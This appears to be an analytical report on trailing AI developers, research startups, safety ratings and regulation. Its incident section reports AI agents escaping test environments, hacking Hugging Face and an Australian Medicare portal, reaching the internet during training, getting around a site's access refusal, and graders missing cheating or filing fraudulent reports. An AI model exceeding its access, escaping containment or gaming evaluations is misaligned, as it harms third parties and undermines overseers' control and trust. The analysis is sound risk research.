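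How far DeepSeek lagged depends heavily on the measure. DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to the leading closed models, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on another Artificial Analysis index, puts it level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind them. The same tracker puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind at release. By then, several other developers had matched DeepSeek. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), V4 Pro scored 52, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a model from the electronics company Xiaomi each scored 54, and the best closed model scored 60.

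None of these followers is small in the sense of the 2020 survey. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, was already spending $216 million a year on computing for research and development by mid-2025. A group that trains its own model with $1 million is years behind, but if it downloaded one instead, it would be only as far behind as Moonshot or Z.ai. The gap is probably somewhat larger in both cases, because the leading developers may have stronger unreleased models.

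### Why arriving second can still matter

A project three months behind the leader adds to the risk only if the leader keeps control of its own AI. In that case, the trailing project reaches the same capability with its own safety methods, and the outcome depends partly on whether the world has prepared in those three months.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a follower has a 20% chance if the leader does not. Without defences, the total risk is 24%. A 50% chance that fully effective defences are ready when the follower arrives lowers the total to 14.5%, and a 90% chance lowers it to 6.9%. With five independent followers and no defences, the total is 69%. With a 90% chance of defences that stop all five, it is about 11%, and adding more followers could never raise it above 14.5%. Good defences therefore limit the danger from a large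 number of projects more reliably than removing a few of them.

How much a three-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress. By the formula used for Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, the leader is about 9% more capable than its follower if capability doubles every two years, and about 8,000 times more capable if it doubles every week. In the slow case, the world has hardly changed by the time the follower reaches the leader's current level. In the fast case, the leader's AI could probably contain the follower's, if the leader still controls its own AI.

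Cybersecurity is a recent test of whether defenders use the interval. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

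The head start helped, but finding a flaw protects no one until the fix reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered, and turn them into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who are slow to deliver a fix can thus show attackers where the flaw is. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have made restricting the leading ones pointless, and that organisations should prepare for attacks instead. This undervalues the head start, since many of those 10,000 flaws would otherwise have been open to attack when GLM-5.3 arrived.

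Loss of control is harder to prepare for. A software flaw has a specific repair, and defenders can tell when they have made it, but nobody has a comparable list of repairs that would make the world safe from an AI that escapes its developers. The leader could use the interval to find a reliable method of control and publish it, which would lower *b* for every follower that adopted it. But Pilz and colleagues point out that some capabilities may favour attackers so strongly that even a much better AI cannot defend against them, and that an AI that is hard to control is also hard to use for defence.

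They also consider a leader that recognises a model is uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. Falling costs would still bring such a model within reach of more developers every year, and one of them might misjudge it, as in the unilateralist's curse. A leader that pauses development to work on safety also uses up its lead. With a three-month lag, the leading companies could pause alone for about three months before Moonshot or another follower caught up, or longer if the followers depend so much on the leaders' advances that they slow down too. An agreement on a longer pause would have to include the developers in this middle group, but it could leave out hobbyists, provided nobody published the weights of a model near the danger level.

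## Well-funded research startups without products, 2024-2026

DeepSeek got close to the frontier by following OpenAI's lead. Since 2024, dozens of startups have raised money to find a different route to general intelligence, or to overtake the leaders on the existing one. Investors call these startups neolabs. They are usually founded by well-known researchers and raise large sums for AI research before they have a product.

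Neolabs are the modern counterpart of the small projects in the 2020 survey. Several have fewer than 30 employees and would have counted as medium-sized in that survey, but they have far more money than most of its 72 projects had.

### How many there are

Leonis Capital, a venture capital firm, gives the largest count, 119 neolabs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Its report appears in Chinese translation in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Radical Ventures, another investor, counts more than 40, with $40 billion between them. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures gives a third figure in 虎嗅's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a translation of a Forbes article.

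| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | AI research companies of many kinds, including robotics, defence and drug discovery |
| Deedy Das, Menlo Ventures | More than 63 | About $48 billion | Startups that put research ahead of products |
| Radical Ventures | More than 40 | $40 billion | Startups seeking long-term technical breakthroughs, typically founded by researchers from leading laboratories |

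All three firms invest in AI startups, so they have a reason to present neolabs as an important trend. IT Juzi, a Chinese company that sells business data, made a narrower count in 虎嗅's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026). It found at least nine AI companies that reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding, all between January and early September 2026. But the nine include a maker of robot hands, which was the only one making a profit.

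Many of the 119 companies on Leonis's list are not AGI projects. Some design drugs or military systems. The list also includes the French developer Mistral, which already has annual revenue of about $400 million. Radical Ventures estimates that neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, while the frontier developers have raised nearly $400 billion, about 27 times as much.

### Seven companies and their methods

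Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company intends to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first. The Chinese journalist 余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Sutskever thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do, and wants a learning method closer to the brain's. SSI has not explained what that method is. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, August 2026) noted that the company had published no research in two years.

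SSI has raised a total of $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake reportedly worth $5 billion, and SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Nvidia had unusual access to SSI's secret research, so its investment is some evidence of progress. But Nvidia also expects to supply the chips, which gives it a reason to invest even if the research is only mildly promising. Investors hinted that a first model would appear in August, but no release seems to have followed.

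Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to start AMI Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. AMI is building a world model, an AI that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. LeCun's design predicts changes in an abstract summary of the scene, because predicting every pixel wastes effort on unimportant detail. One of the team's systems can watch 16 seconds of video and predict the next ten, including how objects move and how the light changes. IT Juzi reports that AMI plans to do only research in its first year and to build a fairly general system within three to five years. AMI is unusual among neolabs in having both a clear method and a deadline.

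David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in Britain. He wants AIs to learn in digital environments by trial and error, without human data. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and a British government fund among the investors. The Next Web later reported six other co-founders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. One investor told Forbes that Silver had pitched without slides or a written plan and had raised more questions than he answered.

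Recursive Superintelligence wants to build an AI that improves itself. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, gave the reasoning in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026): "AI is code, and AI can code." *Recursive Superintelligence*, an article by GV, one of the company's main investors, announces $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The company's first public project is a system with the combined abilities of 50,000 doctors, meant to read papers, design experiments and analyse results as an AI scientist would. In September 2026 the company had fewer than 30 staff and had released no model or paper.

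Discovery Loop has a similar aim and an even more famous team. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals left Google to found it in August 2026. Between them, they had helped create Google's AI chips, its Gemini models and much of the software behind its search engine. By December it had 43 staff and $1.2 billion, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round*. Its agents will run experiments in machine learning first and in other sciences later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*.

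The founders of Flapping Airplanes, Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, are much less established. Their company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at a valuation of $6 billion. It has only a couple dozen staff (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). The company wants to train AI with less data and computing power, and has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Radical Ventures lists it among the developers of energy-based models, which search for the complete answer that best satisfies a set of constraints instead of producing one word after another. It is hard to tell from these descriptions how much of the plan is a new kind of AI and how much is better engineering.

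Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before releasing anything, but unlike most neolabs it now has a product. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. It has also published research on training methods. Tinker and the research are better evidence of competence than most neolabs have offered, although fine-tuning other companies' models is not obviously a route to AGI.

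### Ineffable's two prices

Ineffable sold its shares in two parts at very different prices. The first investors, including the venture capital firm Sequoia, paid $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million before their investment. Roughly a month later, investors put in another $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money, which brought the total to the $5.1 billion reported in headlines.

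The arithmetic works like this, if Ineffable issued no other shares in between:

- The first investors bought 11/66 of the company, or about 17%.
- The second group bought 1.1/5.1, or about 22%, which reduced the first group's stake to about 13%.
- At the second price, that 13% was worth about $670 million, roughly 60 times what the first investors had paid.
- Together, the two groups paid $1.111 billion for about 35% of the company, which implies an average valuation of $3.2 billion.

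The headline figure is therefore about 60% higher than the average price. Selling shares at two prices in one round has become common among neolabs, and companies rarely publish the average. Founders like a high headline number because it attracts staff and later investors. Chipmakers and cloud companies will often pay the higher price because the startup will spend much of the money on their products. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the startup Mercor, called the practice a Sequoia scam. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that this was unfair, since later investors had chosen to pay more than Sequoia was willing to. Sequoia also bought shares in the second part of Ineffable's round, and reportedly invested most of its money at the higher price.

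Valuations can also change without any public technical news. Thinking Machines, valued at $12 billion, sought new funding at about $50 billion in late 2025 but never completed the round. Leonis argues that biotechnology investors can reprice companies after each stage of clinical trials, while neolabs have no comparable series of tests. Only 16 of its 119 companies have disclosed any revenue. For the rest, investors have to rely on the founders' records, new recruits, computing contracts and other investors' interest.

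A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that a project is credible, but the money raised can still buy chips. An inflated valuation could also lead frontier developers to cut precautions, as competing teams do in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Valuations give a rough idea of what investors believe. If a neolab that reached the frontier would be worth $500 billion, a price of $3.2 billion implies a chance of about 0.6% of getting there. Allowing for later share sales and years of waiting would raise that figure, while many investors' hopes of profiting from a takeover or a quick resale would lower it. A neolab could also reach the frontier without building a dangerous AGI. Still, such prices are hard to reconcile with a chance of one in 100,000.

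### Four tests of credibility

Readers can judge a neolab's credibility by whether it has a stated method, people who have done similar work before, enough computing power, and published results.

| Company | Stated method | People who have done it before | Money raised | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Only hints | Yes | About $7 billion | None |
| Thinking Machines | Partly | Yes | At least $2 billion | A product and some research |
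| AMI Labs | Yes | Yes | $1.03 billion | Video prediction |
| Ineffable Intelligence | In outline | Yes | $1.1 billion | None reported |
| Recursive Superintelligence | In outline | Yes | $650 million | None by September 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | In outline | Yes | $1.2 billion | None, only internal figures |
| Flapping Airplanes | In outline | Less clearly | $1.18 billion | None reported |

Almost all of these startups have strong researchers, because investors chose them on that basis. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that the best researchers avoided AGI, which is clearly no longer true. But since nearly every neolab has distinguished founders, their reputations do little to show which of these companies will succeed. Results would be better evidence, but most of the companies have none to show. This lack of results counts most heavily against SSI, which has had more than two years and has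 chosen secrecy, while some of the others are less than a year old.

Whether these startups have enough computing depends on their goals. Radical Ventures says that computing typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending. A company that spends 60% of $1 billion on computing over two years has $300 million a year for it, more than either Z.ai or MiniMax spent in the years that Denain and Wu examined. That is probably enough to follow the frontier some months behind.

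It is far too little to lead by the usual method. OpenAI spent about 17 times as much on computing for research and development in 2024 alone. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Investors have put a total of about 11% of that amount into Leonis's 119 companies. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because Anthropic will spend the money over several years and use much of the computing to serve customers. Even so, a neolab with $1 billion cannot expect to win by building a larger version of what these companies already build.

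Computing may limit these startups more than money does. Radical Ventures thinks a guaranteed supply of it for several years is the scarcer resource. Nvidia has therefore become unusually influential, with shares in 34 of the 119 companies on Leonis's list. SSI's planned tenfold expansion shows how quickly one agreement with a supplier can change a company's prospects, so a rating of small projects by computing power can be out of date within a year.

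### The bet against today's models

The case for taking neolabs seriously is that many of them don't intend to win by scaling, the usual method. Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. He thinks that more scaling will still help, but that the next fundamental advance will need new research. LeCun has long argued that language models cannot lead to real intelligence. Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, and Sutton has co-founded another startup, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

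If these researchers are right, the leaders' spending protects their lead less than it seems to. Byrnes describes an extreme case, brain-like AI that would need very little computing. The neolabs would not need a method that efficient. SSI or AMI could easily afford one that used $300 million of computing a year, though a hobbyist could not.

Neolabs also differ from one another more than the developers who copied DeepSeek did. Radical Ventures lists six approaches: world models, self-improvement, reinforcement learning, continual learning, energy-based models, and diffusion, which produces a whole block of text at once and then refines it. As an invented example, suppose each approach has an independent 5% chance of being what AGI needs. The chance that at least one works would be about 26%, compared with 5% if all the companies were trying the same idea. The urn argument requires projects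 to be at least partly independent, and neolabs meet that condition better than most groups. But they are far from fully independent, because more than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind alone and brought much the same training and assumptions.

Current language model methods are clearly capable of some discovery. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test new algorithms, has improved the company's data centres, chip designs and AI training, as Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops* points out. This makes the strongest claims against language models look doubtful. Radical Ventures describes one such claim behind the reinforcement learning startups, that language models only recombine what people already know and cannot discover anything. Current methods may still be missing something important.

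A neolab could also find the missing idea without being the one to use it. By Alexander's argument, frontier developers would quickly run any major advance on their much larger clusters. Some neolabs would help them do so. Flapping Airplanes, for example, plans to sell its technology to other companies to make their AI cheaper. Other neolabs may run out of money and join a larger developer, as the teams at Inflection, Adept and Character largely did. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs not to reach the frontier and considers absorption by a larger company the most likely outcome. In such cases the neolab's work raises *a* for another company.

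### Do AI research agents favour small teams?

Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop are betting that AI agents can do most of the work of AI research. An agent proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it, studies the result and tries again. The researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system like this in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics thought he had mostly just rediscovered part of AutoML, older methods for tuning AI systems automatically. But AutoML usually relies on random or evolutionary changes, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form its own hypotheses.

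Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 of these automated loops by December 2026, about 116 for each of its 43 employees. Dean says they are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but does not say how he measured this. If he is right, they are doing the work of at least 430 people, and a team's small size is no longer a good reason to dismiss it.

Large developers have agents too, so small teams are not necessarily catching up. In a simple model of when they would, a laboratory can run experiments until it runs out of either staff time or computing power. Agents remove the staff limit, leaving only the computing limit.

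| Invented figures | Large developer | Small team | Large developer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 40 | 25 times |
| Experiments a year that the staff can manage | 20,000 | 800 | 25 times |
| Experiments a year that the computing allows | 200,000 | 4,000 | 50 times |

Before the agents arrive, staff limits how many experiments each can run, and the large developer runs 25 times as many as the small team. Afterwards, computing is the limit, and the large developer runs 50 times as many. The small team is doing five times as much research as before but has fallen further behind. If it had enough computing for 10,000 experiments, the gap would have narrowed to 20 times. Agents therefore help a small team catch up only if it has more computing per researcher than its rival.

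Some neolabs might raise existential risk. Dean says that Discovery Loop already runs experiments on a similar scale to much larger organisations. If it spent half of its $1.2 billion on computing in one year, that would be about $14 million per employee. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026, about $50 billion, would cover about 3,600 people at the same rate. But Discovery Loop could sustain that spending for only two years, even if it paid its staff nothing.

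Other considerations favour the large developers more clearly. Discovery Loop's agents use frontier AI models, and a neolab that rents models from the leading developers cannot use those they keep for internal use. Google can also test an agent's idea in its own data centres and use the improvement in its next model. Sacra considers this a bigger threat to research startups than a better agent. Agents also work best when they can measure success quickly, and Discovery Loop's *Continuous Exploration* says the company's approach should suit "any learning loop with measurable outcomes". But an important new method can look unimpressive in small tests, as the transformer did in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, so agents with little computing power may discard it.

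On balance, automated research favours whoever has the most computing, at least for improving the current kind of model. It helps small teams most when they work on ideas that the leaders are not pursuing and that take little computing to test.

### What they say about safety

SSI is the only one of the seven with safety in its name, and it promises to advance safety and capability together. It also says that having no products protects its work from commercial pressure. That might reduce the temptation to cut corners in a race. But SSI has published no safety method, so outsiders have no more evidence about its safety than about its capability.

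The others have said different things, mostly in general terms:

- Thinking Machines promised at its launch in 2025 to prevent misuse of its models and to share code and data that would help outside researchers study alignment.
- LeCun has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity. The design he published in 2022 includes a fixed set of built-in costs that the AI cannot change by learning, which he believes would keep it under control.
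- Silver and Sutton acknowledged in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AIs acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They thought developers could often correct a badly chosen goal by trial and error.
- Socher told Axios that the self-improvement loop has to be closed "in a correct way", without explaining what that would involve.
- The founders of Flapping Airplanes, when they announced their funding in October, talked about efficiency and the supply of chips.
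- Dean's announcement does not mention loss of control. Discovery Loop has built its own systems for deciding when and where its experiments run, which could help it to monitor or stop its agents, but Dean presents them as a way to work faster.

Trial and error is an adequate safeguard only while the errors are survivable. This matters most for Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop, because Barrett and Baum's disaster scenario starts with a self-improving AI.

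None of these statements gives a value for *b*, but the earlier invented example, in which four large developers carried a combined risk of 9.6%, shows how much it could matter. Suppose that the seven neolabs join them, each with an independent 1% chance of reaching dangerous capability. The total risk rises to 9.9% if the neolabs are as careful as the large developers, and to 12.7% if they are ten times as careless.

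## Safety incidents and safety practice at large and small developers

The best-documented failures of control in 2026 happened at one of the largest developers. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents did things nobody had authorised. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The cases show how a well-funded developer's precautions can fail, but they don't measure b, the chance that a project which reaches dangerous capability loses control with catastrophic results.

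### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI started publishing these cases after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

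Another breach became a political issue in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health system. It retrieved both public and non-public data.
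- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, 83 days after the breach.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable. But he described the impact as "relatively minor", because the data were aggregated statistics and the agent had not accessed anyone's medical records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

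On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The company stopped that run, then paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models until 1 October. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

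None of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense used by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since OpenAI could still stop its models. The Medicare breach arguably comes closer to the looser European definition, because OpenAI could have stopped that agent but did not know it was doing anything that needed stopping.

### Why large resources were not enough

OpenAI had a published safety policy, a dedicated safety team and far more money than any small project. Other leading developers have had similar problems. In August, 51 Democrats in the US House of Representatives signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The following week, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic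 says its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

A large developer also has more to watch. A team with a few hundred runs could read all the logs itself. If one person could check 100 runs a day, checking a billion would take 10 million working days, so OpenAI has to leave most of the checking to other AI models. These models can also fail. In one of the cases Forlini describes, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. The AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag this, and marked some of the responses correct. In October, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks graders may have contributed to OpenAI's problems, because a grader that misses successful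 cheating rewards it and makes it more likely in future.

Greater capability makes these lapses more serious. An agent that cannot get past a website's access controls does little harm by trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classifies Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. This means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Later that month, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version that was more persistent in completing tasks. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but also more likely to keep trying after a refusal.

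Developers run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one of these internal models. A startup that rents a model from OpenAI gets the public version, so it may face less danger from its agents even if it is less careful with them.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that calling these agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The objection fits most of the cases described here, in which agents pursued tasks people had given them by means nobody had approved. These cases show little sign of an AI seeking power for its own sake, so they are weak evidence for the takeover that Barrett and Baum modelled. But one condition in their model is that containment fails, which can happen whatever the AI's goals are.

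### Why small developers have cleaner records

No small project seems to have published a comparable list of incidents. This is poor evidence that small projects are safer, because companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. Even OpenAI's 19 cases are only a selection. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though many may turn out to be trivial.

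An incident becomes public only if the developer notices it and discloses it. A developer that runs fewer agents will have fewer incidents to report.

| Invented figures | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected incidents | 100 | 1 |
| Share that the developer notices | 50% | 10% |
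| Share of those that it publishes | 40% | 40% |
| Expected published incidents | 20 | 0.04 |

The small developer's agents misbehave ten times as often per run as the large developer's, but there is a 96% chance that it publishes nothing. If they misbehaved a hundred times as often, the chance would still be about 67%. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence about a small developer's safety, and OpenAI's long list of published incidents does not show that it is more careless than companies that publish less.

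In this example, the large developer has a hundred times as many incidents, even though it is more careful on each run. If every incident had the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe, the large developer would be more dangerous than the small one. In reality, its incidents would probably also be more serious, because its models are more capable.

### The AI Safety Index

Independent ratings avoid some of these problems because they measure what developers do to prevent incidents. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its latest edition, published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

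The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas that matched their expertise. They used absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

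| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Published a full safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | Yes |
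| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The smaller developers on this list, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, have an average score of 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the other six. Most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, Alibaba and xAI also have enormous resources, but they average only 0.95, and Z.ai scored slightly higher than two of them. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, but credited Z.ai with some useful preparations for responding to incidents. Some companies with the resources for good safety practice do not use them for it.

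With only nine companies, size is also hard to separate from other causes. Two of the three smaller developers are Chinese, and China's rules rely less on companies publishing their own safety policies. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce the resulting bias. The reviewers still criticised the Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, which they called "complete passivity".

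Of the areas the Index grades, existential safety bears most directly on b. It covers a company's strategy for keeping very capable AI under control, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its safety research. The highest grade in this area was a D+. The Index therefore suggests that the leaders are better prepared than the followers, but that none of them is well prepared.

### Objections to the ratings

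The ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The same disclosure bias affects incident reports, but in the ratings it works against secretive companies, which may get a low grade despite taking good precautions that they never describe. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI did not answer the survey, so the experts had less information about them.

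Some indicators also have little to do with control. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. If the experts gave every indicator in an area equal weight, these two would together account for only a thirtieth of the overall score. A more important complaint is that existential safety counts for no more than current harms, an area that includes watermarking and user privacy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

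The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The Index stopped collecting evidence for that grade 16 days before the Medicare breach, but several of the incidents that OpenAI later disclosed had already happened by then. The grade mostly covers how a company tests its flagship models, so it may be a poor guide to how well the company contains an unreleased one.

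Other ratings offer only a limited check on the Index. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and the Index borrows indicators and evidence from it. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which had its last major update in September 2025, examined how leading companies tried to prevent catastrophes, and the Index borrows its data on safety research. Agreement among all three would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among separate investigations.

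### Who publishes a safety policy

The Index grades only companies that have leading models or a record of building them, so it doesn't cover hobbyists or neolabs. The leading developers have published frameworks that set out dangerous levels of capability and what the company will do if a model reaches them. None of the seven neolabs described earlier seems to have published a similar framework.

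Part of the difference comes from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of covered models from Californian and European legislation. A company too small to fall under such laws has less reason to write a policy, and may not need an elaborate one while its models are weak. The lack of a policy is therefore only modest evidence that a neolab is careless.

Having a safety policy doesn't prove that a developer is careful either. In one version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI voluntarily promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached its Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, some safety experts suspected OpenAI had already passed this point. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI,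 Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

Outside inspection would be better evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A neolab with 30 employees could invite one team of assessors, though it could hardly accommodate four.

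### When carelessness matters

The evidence weakly supports the assumption that small projects are more careless. The smaller developers in the Index do worse on average, neolabs have published little, and only four of the 30 small projects in the 2020 survey were active on safety. But nearly all of this evidence concerns what developers say and publish. Nobody has compared how often equally capable agents from large and small developers escape control, and the evidence does not support a figure as precise as the tenfold difference in the earlier examples.

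Anyone who takes OpenAI's incidents as a sign that the leaders have a high b, the chance of losing control once a project reaches dangerous capability, has less reason to worry about whether small projects are even worse. Because b cannot exceed 100%, a small project can be at most 20 times as likely as a leader to lose control if the leaders' b is 5%, and only about three times as likely if it is 30%.

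Carelessness makes the most difference among developers that are close to the frontier. Take the four large developers from the earlier example, with their combined risk of 9.6%, and add one of two groups:

| Added to the four large developers (invented figures) | Total risk if they are as careful as the leaders (b = 0.05) | Total risk if they are ten times as careless (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Three followers with a = 0.25 | 13.0% | 39.5% |
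| 100 hobbyists with a = 0.00001 | 9.6% | 9.7% |

Carelessness adds more than 26 percentage points to the total among the followers and about 0.04 points among the hobbyists. The low grades of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are therefore more worrying than a one-person project having no safety policy, and improving practice at a few companies like these would do more good than improving it at hundreds of hobby projects.

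Open weights are the main exception, because a hobbyist can download a capable model instead of building one. If an open model ever became capable enough to be dangerous, much would depend on how carefully thousands of users handled it, and no one rates their safety practices.

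## Where laws and treaty proposals set the size limit

Legislators who regulate AI developers have to decide which projects are too small to regulate. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all set high thresholds, which tre
s small developers as a low risk. A 2025 proposal for an international agreement would monitor training runs as small as one ten-thousandth of California's threshold, on the grounds that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

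| Rule | Training compute (operations) | Other test of size | What applies above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Safety policies and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Similar duties, with faster reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | The European Commission can add smaller models | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports | Duties began in August 2025 |
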